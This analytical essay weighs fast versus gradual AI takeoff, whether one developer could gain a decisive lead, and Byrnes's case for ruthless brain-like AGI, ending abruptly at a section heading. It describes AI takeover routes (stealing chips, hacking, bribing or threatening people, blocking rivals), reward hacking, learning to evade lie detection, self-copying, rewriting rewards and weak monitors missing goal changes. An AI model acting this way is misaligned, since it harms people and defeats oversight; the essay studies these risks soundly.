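*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes a general case for gradual progress. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the economy and military power, so superintelligence would arrive in a world that had changed a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that this revived and extended an earlier argument by Hanson. Christiano's argument isn't specific to language models, and Greenblatt thinks it applies just as well to whatever replaces them.

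Christiano's supporters can also ask why nobody has found the new method if it would be so valuable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies that could be very profitable, but his counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might still be elegant.

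Byrnes's main answer to Christiano is that a slightly worse version of a brain-like system would be almost useless. A language model becomes useful early because it repeats what people write in a given situation. A brain-like system has to learn from scratch, but it can do so without anyone to copy. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no common language created a new sign language, complete with grammar. Byrnes argues that a language model trained on data without any grammatical language would never do that. He concludes that any obstacle that could keep the new system from superintelligence would also keep it from doing useful work that language models can't do.

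Greenblatt objects that developers could give the new system human data too. People learn from far less imitation data than language models do. If a developer altered the brain's method so that it could also learn from an enormous amount of good human text, perhaps 10²⁶ operations' worth, it would probably become useful sooner. Developers would want the earlier returns, and the public would see weaker versions for longer.

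Byrnes thinks adding imitation to the new method would make it worse. He imagines a module in a woman's brain that makes her say whatever she has heard a friend say in the same situation, and he expects it to interfere with her learning. He thinks being able to predict what the friend would say does help her, but he doesn't count that as imitation. Even if he is wrong and the mixture works as well as a language model, he says his estimate would not change, because it covers only the work that remains after the new method surpasses language models.

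Greenblatt replies that language models do more than repeat their training data, since training on ordinary code from the internet makes them better at programming in many other contexts. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether Byrnes calls the process imitation or prediction, as long as human data makes the system move through the human range more gradually.

DeepMind's Go programs partly support both Greenblatt and Byrnes. The hybrid that learned from human games came first and was already good enough to beat Lee Sedol, as Greenblatt would expect. AlphaGo Zero then did better without any human games, as Byrnes would expect. But science and business have no simulator like Go's, so human data may be harder to replace there.

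Byrnes compares today's language models to the decent Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison works against Byrnes's argument, because it implies that language models will automate a large share of human work before a new method, using vast computing power, overtakes the best people over a year or two. That last step would be quick, but language models would already have changed the world a great deal.

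### The AlphaZero example

Byrnes's favourite example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that succeeded AlphaGo Zero and learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. He says that getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. Greenblatt quantified that extra work.

He measures skill in standard deviations above the median person in a field. In a field of 2 million people, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th, someone four above ranks about 63rd, and someone five above would be slightly better than the best person. For Go, he assumes between 100,000 and a million serious players, which would place the best human at about 4.5. He puts a skilled player at 2 and a strongly superhuman one at 7.5, three deviations beyond the best human, so the system has to gain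 5.5 deviations to get from one to the other.

Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly better than the best, a gain of about 1.9 deviations for a little under three times as much computation. Greenblatt doesn't use this rate directly, because the learning settings changed during the run and no single network size is best for every amount of computation. He estimates a gain of 2 to 4 deviations for each tenfold increase in computation.

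If each tenfold increase in computation adds s deviations, the full climb of 5.5 deviations takes 10^(5.5/s) times as much computation. Greenblatt estimates that the climb takes 30 to 300 times as much, which implies an s of about 3.7 to 2.2. He expects s to be much lower, about 1.2, for AI systems that have just matched the best human researchers. At that rate the climb would take about 40,000 times as much computation.

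The figure of 1.2 comes mostly from language models. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on human exams, and Greenblatt estimates that it used 10 to 30 times as much effective computing power. The gains ranged from 0.5 deviations on the SAT, an American college entrance test, to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about one deviation each in competitive programming. Greenblatt raised the figure a little because other evidence points higher. For example, the correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 deviations for each tenfold increase. He calls the error bars huge.

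The Go results may overstate how fast other abilities would improve, because AlphaGo Zero searches through possible moves before it plays. Greenblatt thinks that without this search, its rate might have been closer to 1 deviation for each tenfold increase. But most of the evidence for a rate of 1.2 comes from systems that learned from human text, and Byrnes expects that kind of learning to slow down near human level. A brain-like system might do better. Greenblatt can imagine a rate of 4 to 6, which would take AI through the human range in months or even weeks.

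These factors measure computation, while Byrnes's 30 person-years measure research, so both estimates can be right. If the first skilled system takes 2×10²² operations to train, as Byrnes's compute estimate implies, a company that can afford 5×10²⁶ could immediately use 25,000 times as much computation. That covers the whole climb at the Go rate and most of it at a rate of 1.2. If instead the first system to match top experts takes 10²⁷ operations, as Greenblatt's comments imply, going another three deviations at a rate of 1.2 would take about 300 times as much computation, or 3×10²⁹ operations, which no company could afford soon. It would need better methods or more chips, and both take time. How fast the system passes through the human range therefore depends heavily on how much computation the first version takes to train.

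### What could slow progress after that

Byrnes lists several ways an AI with a human-like brain could quickly surpass people. Developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it care more about ideas than status, and copy it. The copies could then share what each had learned.

Christiano's side could object that developers can use those advantages before the system reaches human level, to make up for whatever it still lacks. A system with a poor learning method might compete with people early on by running as thousands of fast copies. Progress through the human range would then be smoother, since the easy gains would already be in use.

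Byrnes replies that any gradual scenario requires an obstacle that leaves the system good enough to impress people but still prevents superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He says he can't think of one. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang". He expects that once people broadly understand how the brain figures things out, the remaining tricks will be easy to find in those papers.

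Greenblatt thinks the obstacle is computing efficiency. He expects the first version to have a thousandfold inefficiency that researchers would take a while to remove. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected estimates of pretraining progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. At those rates, removing the inefficiency could take from about 15 months to more than 70 years.

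In a note added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes responded that language models improved gradually, to the extent that they did, because they depend on huge amounts of data and computing power, which brain-like AGI would not need. Whether he is right depends on how much computing power the brain's method would take, and estimates of that are disputed. The neuroscience papers are weaker support, because researchers have had most of them for years and still disagree about what each layer of the cortex does. Byrnes could reply that the papers will become useful only when someone has the main idea, but he has no example of that happening in AI.

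Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that a new method will probably start where language models stop, then improve at the same rate. AI companies have little reason to risk a new method while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects that progress would resume after a few months of confusion while the companies tried ideas they already had. He adds that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT mostly because developers had to scale it up, whereas they have already built the data centres for the next method.

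Alexander's claim about where a new method would start is plausible, and Byrnes nearly agrees. He also thinks nobody will pay attention to the method until it does something that language models can't. But nothing in Alexander's argument ties the new method's later rate of improvement to how fast transformers improved. If existing data centres removed most of a five-year wait, the new method would improve faster than transformers did. Alexander's point about hardware therefore fits a fast takeoff better than a continuation of the old trend.

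### How often technology jumps

Gradual change is common in technology, but sudden jumps do happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated until 2020) tried to find out how often. It collected records such as the longest bridge or the fastest Atlantic crossing, extended each earlier trend, and calculated how many years ahead of the trend each new record came. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, which puts it 95 years ahead of the trend.

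A study of 38 technology trends found 88 jumps that each equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 63 events caused them. Ten of those events caused a jump of more than a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. The trends were chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in technology as a whole.

| Event | What improved | Years ahead of the earlier trend |
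|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |
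| AlexNet, an image recognition network, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | under 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | under 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that the average trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years. That suggests about a 1 percent chance of such a jump in a given decade, but the figure is a poor guide to a paradigm shift because it includes all the years in which nobody introduced a new kind of technology, and several of the largest jumps came when someone introduced one.

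The Atlantic flight closely resembles Byrnes's scenario. Ships and planes both got faster each year, but planes couldn't compete on the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. By the time a plane first crossed non-stop, planes were about four times as fast as ships. A new AI method could likewise improve for years without affecting the market for AI, then enter it far ahead of existing methods. But anyone watching planes could have predicted their lead. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, since rockets had been improving faster than planes for some time.

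The superconductors give some support to both sides. Physicists believed that superconductivity was impossible above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found the first of a new class of materials, which worked at around that temperature, roughly where the old trend stood. In 1987 researchers found another material in the class that worked above 90 kelvin. The weaker material did come first, as Christiano would predict, but it gave only about a year's warning. Of the fifteen trends with at least one sharp change in the rate of progress, fourteen had at least one that coincided with a jump.

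Whether an advance looks like a jump depends on the measure. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been faster than the first telegraph cable. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion than conventional weapons, and the project that produced them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects to explaining jumps away like this, because a historian who can choose the measure and the time span can make almost any event look gradual. The same choices can also make gradual changes look sudden. For AI, the useful measure is probably what a system can do in the world, and by that measure a method that trailed language models for years and then passed them would look like a jump.

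The two AI trends in the study were smooth, which is mild evidence against Byrnes's view, but neither covered a change as large as the one he expects.

### Which premise matters for which kind of shift

If the shift is an addition to language models, such as continual learning, the argument about imitation doesn't apply, because the model is useful from the start. A fast takeoff would then depend mainly on there being no slow bottlenecks left, so continual learning would have to be the last important thing missing. If models also generalise poorly, as Sutskever believes, that problem would remain after continual learning was added. The enormous-effort route matters more in this case, since a model that was already good at research could help to solve the remaining problem.

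A new architecture that still learned from human material would also become useful early, so developers would notice and sell its weaker versions. A fast step to superintelligence would then depend mostly on the architecture having a simple core. If one idea accounts for most of the gain, the architecture could far outperform the transformer as soon as a company trained it at full scale. If the gain comes from twenty ideas, companies would probably find them over several years.

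The case for a sudden arrival of an experience learner depends mostly on the claim that it would become useful only late in its development. If weaker versions were useful earlier, Byrnes's method would go through a visible period like the one language models have gone through. Greenblatt's proposal to mix in human data most directly challenges this claim, and researchers could test the proposal on small brain-like systems long before anyone builds a large one. If human data made those systems useful sooner, a sudden arrival would be much less likely.

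Greenblatt gives about a 3 percent chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 data-centre chips will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10 percent chance of a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI systems can fully automate AI research. He expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. That range overlaps with Byrnes's limit of two years, but Greenblatt expects AI to have changed the world a great deal by then, while Byrnes expects it to look much as it does now.

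## Whether one developer would pull ahead of all others

If a new paradigm is as cheap to train as Byrnes expects, no developer could easily keep it to itself. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that once people have found and developed the method, probably tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He also expects one AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and he sees no way to prevent it. The two forecasts seem to conflict, because an AI with thousands of equals can't overpower them all at will.

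The tens of thousands of groups and the first system's advantage are compatible only if they describe different moments. The groups come after the method is widely known, while the first system that works has its advantage when everyone else still has language models. Before a second system appears, the first would therefore have to gain enough power to stop or absorb all later ones.

### Free energy

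Byrnes thinks one developer would likely pull ahead of all others because the world would be full of "free energy", an idea he takes from Yudkowsky and Christiano. Free energy is any chance to gain money, power or influence that nobody has used yet, such as a poorly secured computer that no one has broken into or fixed, or a chip that rents cheaply because few people are bidding for it. The amount depends on who is looking. A thief can't exploit a flaw in a bank's software without finding it, so a superintelligence could have far more free energy available to it than a person would in the same world.

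Yudkowsky had suggested that the first developers of a safe AI might need it to perform a "pivotal act", one drastic step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that no single act has to be pivotal, because well-behaved AI systems can gradually use up the free energy that a hostile AI would need to grow explosively. If many AIs have already made the profitable trades, repaired the software and rented the chips, a newcomer has few ways left to gain money or computing power quickly.

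He also expects that before any AI can decisively overpower humanity, other strong AI systems will exist that have either greatly advanced human research or killed everyone by more ordinary means. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people would have very little chance of staying in control if extremely powerful hostile AIs were running on a server farm, but they disagree about what the rest of the world would look like by then.

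Byrnes answers by adding intermediate stages to his own scenario. If the new paradigm first produces mediocre AGIs that spend five years running on chips around the world, he thinks a later superintelligence could still crush or outbid them all. If a stage of genius-level AIs comes in between, he argues that at least one of the jumps would release enough free energy for the newcomer to crush everything before it. He says the same about five stages, and thinks the real number of stages would have to be implausibly high before the problem went away.

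### Whether a few stages would use it up

Byrnes is right that if AI systems reach superintelligence in only a few jumps, at least one jump must be large. Suppose, for illustration, that they become a million times as capable over n jumps. At least one jump must then multiply their ability by 1,000,000^(1/n) or more, which is 1,000 for two jumps, about 16 for five, and about 2 for twenty.

Whether a 16-fold jump in ability is enough depends on the resources the newcomer starts with. If influence is ability multiplied by a share of the world's chips and money, a system 16 times as able as the others would need about 6 percent of those resources to have more influence than everyone else combined. A system 1,000 times as able would need 0.1 percent. A very large company might already have 6 percent of the chips, but a small team would have to acquire them. Byrnes expects the team's AI to steal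 them, with each theft making the next one easier.

The argument therefore depends partly on how well people have secured their computers by then, and language models are already changing that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A superintelligence would presumably find many more weaknesses. But defenders can use the same models, and every flaw they repair is one fewer for a later AI to exploit, as Christiano hoped. It isn't clear whether the total number of flaws is shrinking.

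Byrnes's reasoning has a larger gap. It shows that a new generation of AIs would beat the previous one, but not that one member of the new generation would beat the others. If ten companies made the same 1,000-fold jump in the same month, the mediocre AGIs would lose and none of the ten would dominate. A single winner would emerge only if one developer made a large jump and no other developer matched it for some time.

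Byrnes considers whether governments could keep one developer from pulling ahead by banning closed-source AI, so that everyone gets each advance at the same time. He thinks publication would speed up the takeoff, that nobody could enforce the ban against a small group with a few chips, and that the first AI to seize extra chips would still gain an advantage. He also imagines an AI that secures every data centre on Earth and then deletes itself. That might end well, but he points out that the AI would need a decisive strategic advantage to do it.

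### How long a lead has to last

A lead becomes decisive when the takeoff is shorter than the time rivals need to copy the method. Epoch AI measured a similar lag for language models. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. If rivals needed four months to copy a new method, a 24-month takeoff would be one-sixth complete when they began their own, while a one-month takeoff would have been over for three months.

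A head start that lasts a small fraction of the takeoff can give a larger advantage than that fraction suggests. Suppose a takeoff multiplies a system's ability by 1,000 at a steady exponential rate, and rivals follow the same path L months later. If the takeoff lasts T months, the leader finishes ahead by a factor of 1,000^(L/T), or by the full 1,000 if L is at least T.

| Length of takeoff | Leader's advantage if rivals are 4 months behind | Leader's advantage if rivals are 7 months behind |
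|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 times | 7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 56 times |
| 6 months | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 month | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

The final advantage would be larger than these figures if progress sped up during the takeoff, and smaller if it slowed down. Every row falls within Byrnes's two-year limit for takeoff, so his estimate of speed doesn't by itself guarantee a single winner. If takeoff lasted two years, the leader would need some further advantage, such as a very large share of the world's chips, but if it lasted one month, the leader would need almost nothing else.

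The size of the lead also depends on the number of competitors. If N equally able groups finish at random times within 24 months, the average gap between the first and the second is 24/(N + 1) months. That is four months for five groups, about a week for 100, and less than two hours for 10,000. If Byrnes's tens of thousands of groups were all competing before the first success, the winner would therefore have almost no lead. He thinks they won't be, because almost nobody will pay attention to the method until it works. But he also expects its development to depend on researchers who publish their papers and code freely online, so dozens of groups might have most of the ingredients at the same time. The lead would then depend on who found the last ingredient and whether they shared it.

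The leader also needs time to turn ability into power. With a one-month takeoff and a four-month copying delay, it would have three months alone. A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubts this is enough. He argues that an AI's robots and chips would fail within weeks or months without human industry, and that any technology that could free it from long supply chains would take at least a year of real-world experiments. Byrnes replies that an AI could earn or steal a lot of money and break into almost every computer system in the world within days or weeks. It could then hire, bribe, trick or threaten people into doing what it wants, including keeping anyone else from building a rival.

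Stopping rivals is easier than replacing human industry, so the reader's objection is more a reason to expect a later takeover than to expect the leader to lose its lead. But Byrnes's estimate of how much hardware training needs creates a difficulty for his argument. He thinks governments would find it almost impossible to track a training run on about ten data-centre chips. An AI that wanted to stop every such run would also have to find them all, including any on machines with no internet connection. It could search far better than a government, but the less hardware training needs, the more places it would have to search.

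### A slow takeoff with a decisive lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could leave one project with a decisive advantage. He started from Christiano's own expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times as fast. If progress runs at 30 times the normal rate, a company with a one-year lead is ahead by 30 years of ordinary progress. A gap that large can be decisive in war, since a 1915 navy would have had little chance against a 1945 navy with radar and aircraft carriers.

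The argument works only if rivals still take as many months to catch up when everything else moves faster. They might catch up sooner, because they would have better AI systems to help them copy. If copying also became 30 times as fast, a one-year lead would shrink to about twelve days and would again be worth only one year of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo later added a note that his original argument contained a big mistake. The argument still shows that a gradual takeoff doesn't rule out a single winner, and that the outcome depends on whether copying speeds up as much as invention does.

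A similar gap could open under Greenblatt's forecast. If takeoff lasts six months, the short end of that forecast, the four-month lag in the table gives the leader a 100-fold advantage.

### What the four-month lag measures

The four-month figure is a rough guide even for language models. Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5 percent of the samples, which is a lenient test. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. It adds that the true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best systems.

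Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for reasoning about pictures of IKEA furniture assembly. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, reports that the lag on Epoch's general index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1, but warns that the choice of benchmarks can greatly change the result. It also says these tests use simple, standard setups, while people use the models with the specialised coding software they were trained for.

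The gap between two leading companies is often much shorter. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.3 and 155.9 in Epoch's data. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later. If the next shift were an addition to language models, such as continual learning, several companies would already have everything else they needed, so the leader's head start would last only until the others found or copied the addition.

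A new method may be harder to copy than a familiar one. Developers of open models already know roughly how language models work, and they can train on the answers of a rival's model (distillation) as soon as the rival sells access to it. If the leader never released its system, as Byrnes expects, rivals could not distill it and might not know there was anything to copy. The lag could then be much longer than four months.

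The lag could also be much shorter. Developers of language models have to pay for huge training runs, whereas Byrnes expects a training run with the new method to take a couple of weeks on a few chips. If someone published a complete recipe, many groups could follow it within a month. We therefore can't infer from the performance of open models whether the lag for a new method would be two weeks or two years.

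### How quickly earlier methods spread

The history of the transformer and of reasoning models is more direct evidence, although two cases can't establish a rule. Google's researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used it, in June 2018. Anyone could have copied the design in the meantime, and trying it wasn't expensive. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips from 2017, which he thinks equal about two of today's. As Patel remarked, the design became standard only as people tested it at larger and larger scales. It took other researchers time to see how valuable the published method was.

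OpenAI showed what its reasoning model o1 could do in September 2024 but published neither its training method nor the model's raw reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025, along with a description of how it had trained the model. According to an article from that month listed by Epoch AI, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek had worked out a method that OpenAI kept hidden, and knowing that such a method existed must have helped.

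Matching a model on tests is easier than matching it in use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that only more recent open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same programming jobs as closed ones. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are broadly right, open models took nearly two years after o1 appeared to become real competitors in the market, even though R1 had matched o1 on tests within four months.

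R1 was also an easy case because DeepSeek had already trained a strong language model and only had to add a new stage to it. A company copying an experience learner would have no such starting point, though it would hardly need one if training from scratch took only a few weeks.

Sutskever expects a true successor to language models to spread somewhat as reasoning models did. He told Patel that when one company releases such a system, others won't be sure how it works, but it will be clear to them "that something different is possible", and they will then try to work it out. But only a release or a leak can show rivals that such a system is possible.

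### What would keep a method in one company

Secrecy is the strongest force for concentration, and Sutskever already keeps his own ideas secret. Companies that already have capital and hardware also have an advantage. Sutskever thinks a company can prove a new idea without the largest cluster, but that more computing power helps to build the best system, especially when every company is using the same method.

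A small company might therefore make the discovery and then lose the lead. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, has raised $3 billion, while public estimates cited by Patel put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5–6 billion a year. Sutskever replies that his rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide their research among many projects, so the gap for any one idea is smaller than the totals suggest. This is a good reason to think his company could demonstrate a new method, but less reason to think it would keep its lead, because a larger rival could then move its whole cluster to the same method.

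People carry ideas with them when they change jobs. All eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2023, and several founded AI companies. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence when investors valued it at $32 billion. Sutskever refused, but one of his co-founders went to Meta. Sutskever says no one else from the company did. If a method is simple enough to explain in an afternoon, one departure could spread it.

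Patel suggested a way for the first company to keep its lead even if rivals learned the method soon afterwards. Copies of a system that learns like a person could work in thousands of different jobs at once and combine what they learned, which people can't do. The system would get better at everything as the company used it more widely, so a company that started a few months late would have a system with far less experience.

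Sutskever expects several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the same time. He notes that when one AI company has made an advance, others have scrambled to produce something similar and pushed prices down. He thinks companies would then specialise, with one becoming very good at litigation, for example, and others choosing not to repeat the enormous amount of learning it had done. Patel objected that this requires the companies to start at about the same time, since the first company with an AI that could learn this way could put a copy into every job in the economy. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things wouldn't go that way. His examples come from companies that all used the same method, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if one company had a better method.

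### Releasing early or late

Safe Superintelligence began with a plan to go straight to superintelligence without selling weaker products first. When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He said the plan lets the company stay out of the commercial "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. His reasons for changing it were that superintelligence may take a long time to build and that it is valuable for the world to see powerful AI. He said people learn much more from seeing an AI do something than from reading an essay about what AI will do.

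Patel said that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever said that over the previous year he had come to care more about releasing AI gradually and in advance, and that this might change the company's plans. Even on the direct route he would release the system in stages, which leaves open how capable the first public version would be. He imagines something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

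The timing of that first release would also affect the company's lead. Suppose a takeoff lasts twelve months and rivals need four months to copy a method after seeing it work. If the developer shows nothing until the end, its rivals begin their own takeoff four months after it finishes. If it releases a weak version in the third month, they begin in the seventh, five months before the developer finishes. A company that stays silent to avoid a race could therefore gain a decisive lead without intending to.

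A long lead would also give the developer time for safety tests, though Byrnes doesn't predict that anyone will use it that way. If the method leaked, the developer would have to choose between stopping its tests early and letting a less careful rival finish first.

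## Whether the new systems would have alien goals

A single AI that outpaced every rival would be most dangerous if it cared nothing for people, and Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI would very probably be like that. His argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) starts from the source of an AI's abilities. When an AI writes a line that forms part of a skilful plan, something in its training must have picked out that line, because random output almost never achieves anything. Byrnes argues that a language model writes the line because people write such things in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like AGI would write it as part of a plan it wants to carry out, and what it wants would come from its past rewards.

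### How an observation becomes an action

Language models learn by predicting human text, and their predictions then determine their behaviour, which Byrnes calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". Suppose the training text includes thousands of emails in which shop clerks answer complaints, and training raises the probability the network gives the word "sorry" at a certain point in the reply from 0.3 to 0.6. When a company uses the model to answer its own customers, a program draws each word according to the network's probabilities, so the model apologises about six times in ten, though nobody gave it a wish to apologise.

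He argues that brains can't turn predictions directly into actions. When a woman predicts what her friend will say, her brain predicts sounds. When she speaks, it sends commands to the muscles of her throat, and no simple rule translates one into the other. People do imitate each other, but only when they want to. Someone is more likely to try skateboarding after seeing a person she admires take it up, and less likely after seeing a person she despises do so.

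Byrnes's main example is a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer with no social instincts learns that Ahmed wants something, that he gets ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give her a reason to join the queue only if she already likes ice cream. Knowing how Ahmed feels doesn't change this, because it is one more fact about him. Hunters also work out what an animal is thinking, and use that to kill it.

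Most people who see Ahmed also react to him. They feel sorry for him or decide that the queue is for losers, and they want to fit in. Byrnes thinks these reactions come from inborn drives, and that people wrongly assume any intelligent observer would share them. A language model trained on stories about queues would write about waiting its turn, while a system that learned only from reward would learn how queues work, including when it could push in without consequences.

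### How much of a language model comes from imitation

To show how much imitation matters, Byrnes imagines asking a language model for a difficult proof, an example he calls somewhat made up. He guesses that the probability of a correct proof would be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on human ratings, and 30 percent after training on problems with checkable answers.

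On these figures, the probability rises by about 49.5 powers of ten, and pretraining accounts for 47 of them, or 95 percent. Byrnes's own estimate is 99 percent, but the exact share means little, because a longer proof would have been even less likely at the start and pretraining's share would then be larger. Most of that share also comes from learning to write sentences and mathematical notation at all. A mathematician who wanted a proof would care much more about the last step, which makes the model succeed thirty times as often.

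The calculation is also a better guide to where abilities come from than to where goals come from. Picking one pattern of behaviour from a thousand that a model can already produce takes only three powers of ten, so a small amount of later training could decide which motives the model acts on, even if pretraining supplied nearly all of its skill.

Byrnes accepts part of this. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn to betrayal if betrayal were advantageous, and a remainder that is incoherent or bad-tempered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these make up 60, 2 and 38 percent. Training on human ratings removes most of the remainder, but raters can't tell the first two apart, so the ratio between them stays at 30 to 1. Training on checkable problems then rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating, and Byrnes expects this to increase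 the share of treacherous behaviour. He thinks human writing is the only reason the ratio starts out so favourable.

### The argument for ruthless AI

Byrnes gives a more compact version of his case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), written as a conversation with an imaginary optimist. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An AI that can invent a science or build a company must have some way of finding the actions that lead there.
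2. In practice, it can copy what skilled people do, or it can search for actions that bring about outcomes it wants.
3. Copying can't take it far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence has to search.
4. A search uses any means that works, unless the objective counts against those means.
5. Nobody yet knows how to write an objective that rules out everything people would object to.

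Byrnes concludes that a superintelligence would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its ends. He thinks this would hold even without a paradigm shift, because anyone who did turn language models into superintelligence would have to make them rely on search, and the same argument would then apply.

The claim that an AI must either copy or search is the easiest to dispute, since a system can do both. The claim that search is ruthless has more evidence behind it. Before language models became dominant, many AI researchers built agents that learned from reward or planned towards a goal, and these agents regularly found loopholes. One learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. But these were small systems in games and simulations, so they do not show how a capable system would behave in the real world.

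### Writing a reward function

Programmers would write a brain-like AGI's reward function in code, and the system would learn from what the code rewarded, even if they had meant to reward something else. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his introduction to the subject, Byrnes uses Goodhart's law to explain this difficulty. Under this law, people who pursue a measure of their goal get more of what they measure at the expense of everything else. In one often-told story, a Soviet factory earned a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a fixed supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. In a case from AI, an automated search for programs that label images found one that inferred the labels from where the pictures were stored on the disk.

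A superintelligence would understand that its programmers didn't want this, but Byrnes points out that understanding a goal is different from adopting it. He borrows a thought experiment from Alexander in which aliens arrive, prove that they created humanity, and explain that they meant people to eat their children. We would understand their intention and fight them anyway.

Giving a person a button that rewards the system for good behaviour doesn't solve this either, since the system might learn to force the person to press it. Punishing lies has a similar weakness, because it teaches the system to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest. Suppose a successful lie earns the system 10 points and a detected lie loses it 100. Lying then gains points on average whenever the chance of detection is below about 9 percent (10/110). A penalty of 1,000 lowers the threshold to about 1 percent,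 but a system that keeps getting better at lying will eventually push its chance of detection below that too.

Byrnes calls reward functions of this sort "behaviorist" because they depend on what the system does or what happens in the world, but not on what the system is thinking. He believes they always lead to badly misaligned AGI. He wants a reward function that also responds to the system's thoughts, but says nobody has worked out how to write a good one.

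Developers might instead train a second network to rate how good the system's behaviour is, as they do for chatbots. Byrnes replies that these ratings only slightly adjust a chatbot, which already behaves much like a person after pretraining. Developers add a penalty to keep the chatbot close to its pretrained state, because a model trained harder to earn high ratings finds nonsense that fools the second network, such as the word "bean" repeated endlessly. A brain-like AGI would not start with human-like behaviour, so developers would have to train it hard on rewards to build its behaviour from nothing. Byrnes expects the result to be a capable planner with strange goals.

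### Goals that change as the system learns

Even a well-written reward function might not determine what the system wants. A brain-like AGI would choose plans with its value function, which may be wrong about plans the system has never tried. Usually the reward would correct the mistake once the system tried the plan. But if the plan is to rewrite its own reward function or copy itself to another computer, the correction would come too late. The system might also avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as a person may refuse an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted.

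Byrnes also expects such a system to keep changing as it discovers new ideas and options. Suppose it wants to keep its customers satisfied, and after a year it finds that it can create simulated customers who are always satisfied. Its earlier rewards may not settle whether simulated customers count. A system that had good intentions during testing could therefore have different ones a year later.

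One common proposal is to have a weaker, trusted AI check the stronger one's work. Byrnes doubts that this would catch a change in the stronger AI's goals. If the stronger AI had spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, a checker that looked at one decision in a thousand would have to learn most of what the stronger AI knew to judge that decision. That learning might change the checker's goals too. This worry is reasonable for projects where each decision builds on the last, but less so for work that can be checked on its own, such as a proof.

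### Why people are often kind

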